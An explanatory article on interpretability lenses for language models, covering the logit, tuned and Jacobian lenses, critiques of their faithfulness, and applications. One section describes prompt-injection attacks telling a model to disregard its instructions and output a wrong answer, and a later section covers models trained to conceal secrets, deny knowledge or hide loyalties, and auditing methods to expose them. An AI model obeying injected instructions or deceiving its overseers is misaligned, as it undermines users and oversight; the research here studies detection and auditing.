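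The constant b_ℓ raises a similar problem. If a state contained no useful information, the translator's best output would be roughly the average of the model's final distributions, in which common words rank highest. This could also explain why Gupta and colleagues found frequent words in early layers with the tuned lens. The model may be predicting common words there, or the translator may be producing them because the state contains little useful information.

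Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same parts of the state. Their method, causal basis extraction, finds the direction whose removal changes the lens's output most, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they replaced the state's value along it with the average value over a dataset. Setting the value to zero could make an uninformative direction look important. If every state has a value near 5 along some direction, a zero would disrupt the output simply because zero never normally occurs there.

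They applied this method to the tuned lens at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, then removed the same directions from the model's own state and ran the remaining layers. Directions with larger effects on the lens also tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. No direction had a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since removing even the least influential directions changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

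A direction in the model's state could matter to both the lens and the model but affect their outputs differently. If a change to the state doubles the lens's probability for "dog", the model's final output should move in a similar way. Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia 160M. At each layer, they took the part of the state that lies along the lens's ten most influential directions and replaced it with the corresponding part of the state from a randomly chosen text. They compared the resulting change in the lens's log-probabilities with the change in the model's, giving more weight to tokens to which the model gave higher probability. The two changes agreed better at later layers, and at every layer agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

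These experiments largely address the worry that probes may pick up information the model never uses. They do much less to address the Colosseum objection. If the translator turns "Colosseum" into "Rome" and the later layers do the same, removing the "Colosseum" direction will damage both outputs, and replacing it with the "Eiffel Tower" direction will move both towards "Paris". The lens would therefore pass both tests even if the layer had not predicted a city.

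The translator is affine, which limits what it can add, because it treats a direction the same way in every context. If it turns "Colosseum" into "Rome", it will also push towards "Rome" after "The Colosseum was built by", where the later layers would not. Training would preserve this shortcut only if it helped on average. A more useful test would compare contexts where a fact should affect the next word with contexts where it should not.

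Another experiment in the paper is evidence against the simplest form of the objection, that the tuned lens just predicts the final answer. Earlier research with the logit lens used prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers, and found that answers read from the middle layers were often less affected by these errors than the final output was. Belrose and colleagues repeated this with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, on which the logit lens works poorly. On a task about the relation between two sentences, accuracy peaked at around 40% to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the end. A lens that only predicted the final answer would have scored at chance throughout. The better early answers must depend on something in the early state, though the translator may have helped turn it into an answer.

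FAR and EleutherAI describe the tuned lens's output as the best prediction that "can be made from" the intermediate state. This description is more cautious than calling the output the layer's own prediction, and the evidence supports it better. The Jacobian lens of 2026 replaces the trained map with one calculated from the model's derivatives, which avoids fitting the map to the final outputs.

### Transfer between layers and iterative refinement

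Belrose and colleagues use the tuned lens to argue that transformers perform iterative inference, meaning that each layer updates a provisional prediction of the next token. The steady fall in perplexity from layer to layer is consistent with this. In a forum comment, Blaine, who works at the AI company Noeon Research, objected that perplexity would fall in almost any deep network. Blaine's example was the image classifier Inception, which first detects lines, then curves and circles, and eventually eyes and faces. Faces reveal more than lines about what an image shows, so a lens trained on each layer would do better at later layers, even though the early layers contain no provisional answer.

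Blaine would find a single lens that works at every layer convincing evidence that the layers update one consistent representation. The closest test in the paper applies the translator for one layer of Pythia 12B to the states of another. The transfer penalty is the increase in the translator's loss compared with its loss on its own layer. Penalties were low overall but grew with the distance between layers. They were also lower where the two layers' covariance matrices were more alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Translators transferred worse from layers with the rogue dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction.

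Blaine considers these results suggestive but not compelling, since the penalties are clearly above zero. The paper's definition of the penalty is another reason for caution. Later states usually contain more information about the next token, so when a translator is applied to a later layer, this extra information can partly offset the effect of mismatched coordinates. A small penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that two layers represent the prediction in nearly the same way.

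The logit lens is already a single lens for every layer. It works fairly well on GPT-2, which is some evidence that the model's layers share a representation of the next token. Its failure on GPT-Neo is evidence that not every model's layers share one that W_U can decode. Blaine's test is stricter than the claim requires. A model could refine one prediction across all its layers while rotating its coordinates a little at each one, and then no single lens would work for every layer.

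In one of two further experiments that do not use translators, Belrose and colleagues compared what each layer of Pythia 6.9B adds to the residual stream with the gradient, the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. At every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly away from the gradient in 95% or more of cases, so it tended to reduce the error. The effect was much larger than chance would produce in a space of over eight million dimensions, but the cosine similarity never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude, which means that at most 0.25% of an addition's squared length lay along the gradient. Most of what a layer adds could therefore serve other purposes.

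In the other, they removed one layer of Pythia 6.9B at a time. Removing the first layer badly damaged the model, but removing any other barely changed its perplexity. This is stronger evidence against the comparison with Inception, because if each layer built features that the next one needed, removing a middle layer should do serious harm. The result fits well with layers that make small changes to a shared representation. But that representation could consist of features that help predict the next token, which only the later layers combine into a prediction. Small transfer penalties are also compatible with this possibility, so they are stronger evidence for gradual change than for a prediction present from the start.

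The layer at which the tuned lens's top guess stops changing seems to reflect something real about the model. Belrose and colleagues called the number of layers this takes the prediction depth. Using 143 copies of Pythia 12B saved during training, they compared each question's prediction depth with how late in training the model settled on its answer. On all 11 tasks for which they report results, questions that the model took longer to learn also tended to need more layers. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.66 and were higher than the logit lens's on eight tasks. On a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so a researcher with only the logit lens would have drawn the opposite conclusion. The translators were trained only on the finished model, so they probably did not create this relationship.

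### Fine-tuned models and changes to the paper

The latest version of the paper also tests whether a lens trained on one model works on another. Vicuna 13B is a chat model made by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 13B on conversations. Belrose and colleagues combined translators trained on LLaMA with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On web text and similar material, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations with an AI assistant, they found no significant difference. This saves researchers from training a new lens for every fine-tuned model, and suggests that fine-tuning changed very little in the representations the lens uses.

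This experiment can't have been in the March 2023 paper, because Vicuna appeared on 30 March and the web-text dataset in April. The author order also changed. Igor Ostrovsky is sixth of eight in the citation in FAR and EleutherAI's documentation, but second in the 2025 version. The documentation credits the original idea to Ostrovsky and Stella Biderman.

### Detecting malicious prompts

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens could help detect prompt injection, an attack that inserts text telling a model to ignore its instructions. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added message telling it to disregard all other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability that the lens gave each possible answer at every layer. They then ran two standard outlier detection programs, trained only on normal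 prompts, on these records.

The results are AUROC scores, where 1 means the detector always rates an attacked prompt as more unusual than a normal one, and 0.5 is chance. The table shows five of the tasks, using the local outlier factor method for both lenses. The baseline uses no lens and measures how far a state from the middle of the model lies from the states that normal prompts produce.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline | Model's score, normal → attacked |
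|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |
| MC TACO (questions about time) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |

The tuned lens reached perfect or nearly perfect scores on five of the nine tasks, and it usually did better than the logit lens. The abstract's claim that the method detects malicious inputs with high accuracy is true of those five, but the simpler baseline matched it on all five, and the tuned lens clearly beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline does consistently well. They suggest combining the two methods, since the baseline uses many dimensions of a single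 layer and the tuned lens uses a few numbers from every layer.

They also report that detection is nearly perfect where the attack pushes accuracy well below chance. MC TACO does not fit this explanation well, because the attack nearly destroyed the model's performance there and the tuned lens still detected it poorly. All the attacks also used the same wording apart from the wrong answer, so a detector could score well by flagging any odd ending to the prompt. The experiment does not show how it would respond to a harmless message in the same place or to an attack written to look like ordinary text.

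## Later methods that turn internal states into words

The tuned lens keeps most of the logit lens's design. It takes a state from the residual stream and scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. Other researchers applied W_U to the model's weights instead, predicted tokens further ahead, or replaced the list of scores with sentences. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which adds one matrix to the logit lens's formula, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026).

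### Weights instead of states

The earliest of these changes date from 2022. Mor Geva and colleagues started from the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

m = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + c_3 v_3 + …

Training sets the vectors v_i, and the text determines the coefficients c_i. GPT-2 small has 3,072 such vectors in each layer. Since the MLP adds this sum to the residual stream, W_U v_i shows which tokens v_i promotes, if one ignores normalisation. Geva and colleagues found that the top tokens for a vector often share a theme. They then chose ten vectors in GPT-2 that promoted harmless words and kept them switched on while the model wrote, which cut the toxicity of its text by almost half.

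Guy Dar and colleagues extended the idea to the other weights, including those of the attention blocks. An attention matrix projected this way becomes a table of token pairs that shows how a token at one position affects the scores of tokens at another. They used such projections to transfer a classifier from one model to another with the same vocabulary, without training the second model on the task.

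These methods need no input text. They show what a component would write if it were active, but they don't show when it is active or whether later layers keep what it wrote. Representational drift affects them as it affects the logit lens. Researchers still use the projection to label other vectors. Gurnee and colleagues mention sparse autoencoder features and steering vectors as examples.

### Tokens further ahead

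*Future Lens*, by Koyena Pal and colleagues (2023), measures how much a single state reveals about the tokens after the next one. The researchers took a state from GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model, and inserted it into a separate run of the model. That run began with a short series of vectors trained to make the model continue as it would have in the original text. At some layers, they could predict the model's later tokens from one state with more than 48% accuracy. The trained vectors may produce some of these predictions themselves, as a translator may in the tuned lens. *Future Lens* is now mainly a forerunner of the Jacobian lens, which also takes later tokens into account but requires no training.

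### Descriptions in sentences

*Patchscopes* (2024), by Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues, uses the model itself to translate internal states into words. A researcher copies a state from one run into a run on a second prompt, which is a form of activation patching, and lets the model continue the text. The second prompt might repeat a few words ("cat → cat; hello → hello") and end with a placeholder. If the researcher puts the copied state in the placeholder's position, the model tends to write the word that the state represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also took two-step questions that the model had got wrong and moved the state that held the first step's answer to the position where it was used in the second step. The model then answered some of these questions correctly.

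*Activation Oracles* (December 2025), by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, trains a language model to take in another model's internal states and answer English questions about them. The oracle learns from examples with known answers. The researchers tested it on four tasks, including some where the answer did not appear in the text because they had trained it into the model being studied. The best oracles matched or beat earlier methods based on internal states on all four tasks and were the best method of any kind on three.

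Unlike a ranked list of tokens, a sentence can express how concepts relate to each other. But Gurnee and colleagues point out that these methods take far more computation than a lens, and that a fluent description may have no basis in the state it is supposed to describe.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a researcher slightly changes one entry of a state at layer ℓ and lets the remaining layers run. The final state at that position will shift, and so will the final states at later positions. The Jacobian is the matrix that records these shifts. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes with entry j of the earlier one. Gurnee and colleagues compute it with backpropagation, the procedure that also provides derivatives during training, and then take an average:

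J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over one thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used to train the model. To read a state, the researcher multiplies it by this matrix before the usual normalisation and unembedding:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. According to *REVEAL* (2026), the released code sums over the later positions t′ and averages only over t and the prompts. For prompts of equal length, this multiplies the matrix by a constant (64.5 for 128 tokens, if every pair of positions counts equally in the average), which the normalisation removes.

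The rotated toy example shows what the extra matrix does. The state is (−1, 2), and the later layers turn every state a quarter turn clockwise, which gives (2, 1). Raising the first entry by 0.1 changes the final state by (0, −0.1), and raising the second by 0.1 changes it by (0.1, 0). Dividing these changes by 0.1 gives the columns of J_ℓ, so its rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The tuned lens had to learn this matrix from many examples, whereas here it comes directly from the model's computation. Since J_ℓ h_ℓ = (2, 1), the lens gives A 73% and B 27%.

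The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ when the later layers add the same vector for every text, such as the (1.5, 0) added to (0.5, 1) in the original toy example. The tuned lens learns this vector as its constant b_ℓ. The derivative of a constant is zero, so J_ℓ is the identity and the Jacobian lens gives the same reading as the logit lens.

| Lens | Correction before unembedding | Top guess, rotated state | Top guess, constant addition |
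|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | B, 91% | B, 59% |
| Tuned lens | Trained matrix and constant | A, 73% | A, 73% |
| Jacobian lens | Average derivative | A, 73% | B, 59% |

The model's final choice is A in both cases, so the tuned lens is right both times as a predictor of that choice. The Jacobian lens leaves out the constant because it is meant to show what the state itself disposes the model to output.

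### Why the derivatives need averaging

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that a model's Jacobian depends on the prompt and the position because the model is nonlinear. A Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes a state's general effect on the output with its effect on that particular prompt. For example, on Gurnee and colleagues' prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a small push towards "spider" should make "8" more likely, because the later layers are about to compute the number of legs. In most other texts, the same push would make the model slightly more likely to write "spider", either immediately or later on. Suppose the push raises the score of "8" by 5 on one prompt in a hundred and the score of "spider" by 1 on the rest. Averaged over all the prompts, it raises "8" by 0.05 and "spider" by 0.99, so the lens shows "spider".

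Averaging also weakens the tuned lens's shortcut, in which a translator turns "Colosseum" into "Rome" before the model does. Later layers make that step only in some contexts, so it contributes little to the average. But a step they make in nearly every context would still show up in the average.

The idea of averaging Jacobians came from Hernandez and colleagues, who used a few examples to build a matrix for a single relation. For example, a matrix for "plays the instrument" turned the state for Miles Davis into one for "trumpet". The Jacobian lens covers everything the model may go on to output, rather than a single relation.

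Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains why using the derivative should work better than fitting a map to the outputs. His explanation is in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of commentaries that Anthropic invited. A fitted map learns what usually follows when the model's internal state represents basketball, including anything later layers compute from it. A tiny push along the "basketball" direction is too small to trigger that further computation, so the derivative mostly reflects what the state already represents.

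However, the two approaches are mathematically closer than this suggests. By Stein's lemma, the average derivative of a function of normally distributed inputs equals the coefficients of a linear regression of its output on those inputs. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this connection to relate the Jacobian lens to the best linear readout. If states were normally distributed and each final state depended only on the earlier one, averaging derivatives and regressing the final states on the earlier ones would give the same matrix. Real states are not normally distributed. The final state also depends on other positions, whose contents are correlated with the state being read, and the derivative holds these fixed while a regression does not.

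The tuned lens also differs in that it predicts only the next token. Nanda points out that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the Jacobian lens to the current position, it did only mildly better than the logit lens on their tests. Much of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage therefore comes from including later positions. Nanda adds that the tests may understate the restricted version's advantage in earlier layers, because a concept often remains readable into later layers, where the logit lens can also find it.

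### Comparisons with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. In one example, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could reach the answer, "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it showed fragments such as "vah" in layers before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards. The researchers chose this and five other prompts to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so the examples don't show how common those weaknesses are.

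A more systematic test used six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate concept that did not appear in the prompt and was not the next token. A lens's score was how often the concept appeared among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions and word associations, and larger on translation, order of operations, poetry and typing errors.

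The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on word associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the state at a full stop or a line break, where the next token carries little information about the concept. A lens trained to predict the next token could hardly do well there, so the test supports the narrower conclusion that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate steps.

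When the researchers instead measured how closely each lens matched the model's own output, the tuned lens did best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens did worst of the three through most of the network. Belrose and colleagues had used agreement with the output as their main evidence for the tuned lens, but on Sonnet 4.5 the tuned lens also showed the fewest intermediate steps.

Gupta and colleagues found common words in other models' early layers, and the comparison also helps show whether such words come from the states or from the translators. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. When they removed the lens's constant, its readings became nearly the same as the logit lens's. The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens at these layers only because of the constant, which is the same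 for every text. This is good evidence that the translator supplies the common words in Sonnet 4.5, though other models may differ.

Despite these results, Gurnee and colleagues describe the logit lens as "quite useful in practice". It showed much of the same content in the later layers and needed no preparation.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

A lens may find a concept that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues replaced concepts inside the model. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the residual stream associated with one token. They measured how much of the state lay along the directions for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts and left the rest of the state unchanged. If the first two entries of a state (3, 0.5, 7) were the amounts of "spider" and "ant", the result would be (0.5, 3, 7). The real directions are not at right angles to each other, so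 they used a pseudoinverse to separate the two amounts.

They made this swap at every position in the prompt about the animal that spins webs. Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6, although neither "spider" nor "ant" appears in the prompt or the answer. They then repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions, each time with a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

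The model seems to use an intermediate concept, such as "spider", before it has computed the answer, such as "8". The researchers swapped intermediate concepts ("spider" for "ant") and answers ("8" for "6") at different layers, and the concept swaps took effect roughly 17% earlier. If the "spider" direction had worked because it already contained some of the direction for "8", both kinds of swap should have taken effect at about the same depth.

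On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for an intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. Swaps made with the Jacobian lens also succeeded substantially more often. But a direction with half the effect of another can still change what a model does, so Barez and colleagues' claim that the older lenses are largely not useful for intervention is too strong for the logit lens.

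Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts that the lens finds to the contents of the "global workspace" in a theory of conscious access that the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache helped develop. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

### Single tokens and noisy early layers

The Jacobian lens has one direction per token, so it can only name concepts that fit in a single token. When Sonnet 4.5 read a transcript about blackmail, the lens showed "black" and "ext". For a question that depended on photosynthesis, its closest reading was "phot". On two-step questions whose intermediate concepts ranged from one to four tokens, both reading and swapping the concepts with the lens became much less successful as the concepts got longer.

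Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that led up to the word, then averaged the model's states just before it. They corrected this average for what the states had in common and used the result as the word's direction. The lens worked about equally well for concepts of every length, but it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and each word required a few hundred runs of the model.

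The effect of the single-token limit depends on the model's vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen models have single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. When Nanda and two of his students applied the Jacobian lens to a Qwen model, phrases meaning "what does it mean" appeared on puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry. Pushing the model's states away from these phrases made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. They call the result preliminary because such a push can also simply damage the model.

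The lens's readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5 and most useful between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. Some failure there would not be surprising, because the lens approximates many nonlinear layers with one average derivative. Even in the useful range, some readings make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often.

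A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts are related. The tokens "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a state that represents a spider's eight legs, or from one that represents a spider and eight legs belonging to something else.

### Reproductions on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic can't examine Claude's internal states, but Gurnee and colleagues released their code, and the website Neuronpedia hosts lenses for open models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses the hosted lenses for Qwen and Llama. Its own version of the code matched the original to within 10⁻⁸ when both were run on the same model. This confirms others can reproduce the calculation, but not that the readings mean the same thing in every model.

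Nanda and his students, who had seen an advance draft, tested this on Qwen 3.6 27B using a lens computed from 25 prompts. Nanda writes that they replicated the core claims, but the results on the six kinds of prompt were mixed. The results for translation and typing errors replicated. Word associations scored poorly, which Nanda attributes to a test that accepted only one answer. He counts them as a success after inspecting examples. The results for poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model.

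The two-step questions matter most because swaps on them were the main evidence that Claude uses the concepts the lens finds. On Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. If so, swapping countries could work only because it also swaps some of the capitals. The Qwen experiment can't rule out this explanation, which the depth comparison had made unlikely on Sonnet 4.5.

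A smaller comparison supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can reveal a concept at an earlier layer than the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community blog, tries both lenses on Gemma-3-4b, a 34-layer Google model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "Spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The comparison uses a single prompt, but the model is small enough for readers to repeat the test.

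The Jacobian lens's advantage can also be slight. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) uses both lenses on Minerva-7B to look for answers that are readable inside the model but suppressed in its output. Between 61% and 94% of the depth, the Jacobian lens found such answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the Jacobian lens already showed the names of competing painters at 16% of the depth, well inside the range where readouts are mostly noise in Sonnet 4.5. From 64% onwards, the two lenses were almost indistinguishable on that question. The logit lens may be enough for a researcher interested only in the later layers of such a model.

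Preparing a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per prompt for each entry of the residual stream vector. For a vector of 4,096 entries, a thousand prompts take about 4.1 million passes, although software can run many at once and each pass covers every layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses on Sonnet 4.5, and ten prompts would take about 41,000 passes for a vector of 4,096 entries. Nanda and his students used four prompts to prepare a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The lens seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly.

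*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests more broadly, using eleven families of experiments from the original study on Qwen and two looped models, Ouro and Huginn. Looped models pass their states through the same layers several times. The three models succeeded on different families of experiments, and the differences corresponded to how the models had been trained to interact with users rather than to their size. In the looped models, concepts persisted from one pass to the next, but an intervention using one lens's directions did not carry over.

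## What the logit lens is used for, and what its output proves

Researchers still use the logit lens alongside these later methods. In 2025 and 2026, they used it to study how models switch between scripts, why models miscount letters, what information they withhold and whether they solve problems step by step. Most of these studies use the lens for a first look at the internal states and then test the resulting hypotheses with other methods.

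### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), by Chris Wendler and colleagues, found English representations in the intermediate layers of a multilingual model when it handled non-English text. The language depends on the model, since Zhong and colleagues later found that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese according to the target language. In 2025, Saji and colleagues reported a similar effect for scripts. When a model translated into a language with a non-Latin script, pieces of the translated word appeared in Latin letters in the intermediate layers.

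Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, looked for the same effect in transliteration, which rewrites a word in another script without translating it. In one example, Llama-2-13B rewrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Between layers 20 and 40, the lens showed "ka", "adu" and "va" before the corresponding Devanagari characters appeared. The researchers then counted how often, across about 130 words, the lens gave a romanised piece of the word a probability above 10% in a model's last ten layers. Romanised pieces appeared for all five target scripts and in all five models, and they were more common than in Saji and colleagues' translation tasks.

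The lens can only show tokens, which could bias its output towards Latin letters. Llama 3's tokeniser splits Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own, whereas a Latin piece such as "ka" can be a single token. But Llama-2-13B has single tokens for Devanagari characters, and the romanised pieces appeared there too, so this bias can't fully explain them.

Gurgurov and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find out what controls its choice of script. They ran the model on Hindi prompts written in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five attention heads (the units that make up an attention block) with outputs from the same prompts in Devanagari. Doing this at every generated token switched the model to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Patching only the first token worked on 36% of them, and patching five random heads worked on none.

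These heads affect the script of the output. However, the researchers patched heads during ordinary question answering and did not remove the romanised pieces during transliteration, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs "ka" to write the Devanagari character. They describe the lens results as "a decodability signal rather than direct causal evidence".

### Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

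Language models are bad at counting letters. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always gave the same answer, usually 1, while Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

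Linear probes gave a different picture. At the last token of the word, they recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for words they had not seen in training. The researchers then used the logit lens to find where the correct answer loses out. For prompts that the model got wrong, they measured

gap = P(answer the model gave) − P(correct answer)

before each attention block and each MLP, so that they could attribute changes in the gap to particular components. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened it by about 9 percentage points and its MLP by another 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points.

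Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress a correct answer the model has already computed. The measurements support only a weaker conclusion. The gap has to be positive at the final layer because the researchers selected prompts the model answered wrongly. It also grows whenever the wrong answer becomes more likely, even if the correct one never becomes less likely. The probes did worse at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, than at the end of the word, so some of the information may never have reached the position where late layers could suppress it.

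Activation patching gives some support to the stronger claim. When the researchers patched in the output of one head in Qwen's last layer from a run on the correct prompt, the model's preference for the correct answer fell by 10% to 15% of the normal range. A more direct test would be to switch off the suspected components and see whether the model counts better.

### Words that a speech model expects to hear

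PersonaPlex is a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, applied the lens to it while a user asked it to compare energy sources and "explain their pros and cons". After the word "their", the lens showed "own" and "pro", although the model was silent. The model was apparently predicting the user's next words while it listened.

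When a user interrupted the model while it was speaking, these predictions took about 0.6 seconds to return. The researchers suspected that the model missed the start of the interruption because it was slow to switch from speaking to listening. They built a steering vector from the difference between its states when speaking and when listening, and added it when the interruption began. On questions where the first word was essential, such as "Submarine flies in the clouds, right?", correct answers rose from 28% to 45%. This supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the predicted words themselves help the model understand speech.

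### Secrets that a model was trained to keep

To discover a model's secret, as to detect a planted backdoor, an auditor only needs the information to be readable. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested the lens for this purpose on three kinds of model:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The User Gender model answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing.
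- The third model follows an extra instruction hidden in the prompt in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, but refuses to reveal it.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It read an exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the lens's top tokens at a middle layer, and guessed the secret. On ordinary prompts, these tokens made the auditor significantly more successful in most settings. As a control, the researchers gave the auditor tokens from the original model, which had not learned the secret. These generally did not help, which is good evidence that the useful tokens reflected the secret and not just the topic of the conversation. The exception was the Base64 model, because the original could already decode some Base64.

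The lens was less useful when the prompts asked for the secret directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a request without representing the secret internally, so there may be nothing for the lens to read. A much simpler method worked better, in which the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the model continue. This and a similar trick succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models, but worked less well on Taboo.

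The training data also affected how well the lens worked. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the models' internal states that methods using those states looked unrealistically effective. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier paper on Taboo models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), the lens seemed to do better than sparse autoencoders. That result may not generalise either, because the lens may have done better only because each secret was a single token.

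*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditing methods more broadly, on 56 models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Both studies suggest that an auditor should try good prompts before looking at internal states, at least on models like these.

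### A readable value and a value that the model uses

A high-ranked token shows that the state aligns with that token's row of W_U. At the position that produces the next token, this alignment counts towards the final logit unless later layers cancel it. At any other position, the information can affect the answer only if an attention block copies it, and the lens can't show whether that happens.

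Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, combined the lens with interventions to find out. They studied CODI, a method that trains a model to work through a problem in a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. Their main model had three layers and took six of these latent steps before answering. Each problem gave it three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and required two calculations:

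s₂ = x₁ · x₂ + 1 (mod 50)

s₃ = s₂ · x₃ + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value s₂ is 13, and the answer s₃ is 66 − 50 = 16. This model was trained to produce the answer and to match an internal state copied from a version that wrote out its steps, so it was unclear whether the model would compute s₂ at all.

The lens showed s₂ at all six latent steps, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, compared with 0.02 for a uniform guess among 50 values. Without further tests, the researchers might have concluded that the model keeps s₂ available throughout and uses it at the end.

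They then ran the model with a wrong x₂, replaced the state at one position with the state from a correct run, and checked whether this restored the right answer. In a separate experiment, they blocked the answer position from attending to any of the latent steps or the markers around them, which reduced accuracy to 3.8%, and then allowed access again to one position at a time.

| Position | Is s₂ readable? | Accuracy recovered by replacing the state | Is access to this position alone enough? |
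|---|---|---|---|
| Marker before the latent steps | Yes, with a probe | 100% after layer 2 | No |
| Step 1 | Yes | About 80% | Mostly |
| Step 2 | Yes | About 70% in earlier layers | Mostly |
| Steps 3 and 4 | Yes | 0% | Mostly |
| Steps 5 and 6 | Yes | 0% | No |

The two experiments test different things. Replacing the marker's state works because the model computes all the latent steps after it, so the correction spreads. Replacing the state at step 3 leaves the wrong value at steps 1 and 2, where the answer position can still read it. Steps 3 and 4 may therefore still be useful despite the 0% there, and the attention experiment shows that they can supply the value on their own. At steps 5 and 6, neither experiment showed that the model uses s₂, although the lens could read it there.

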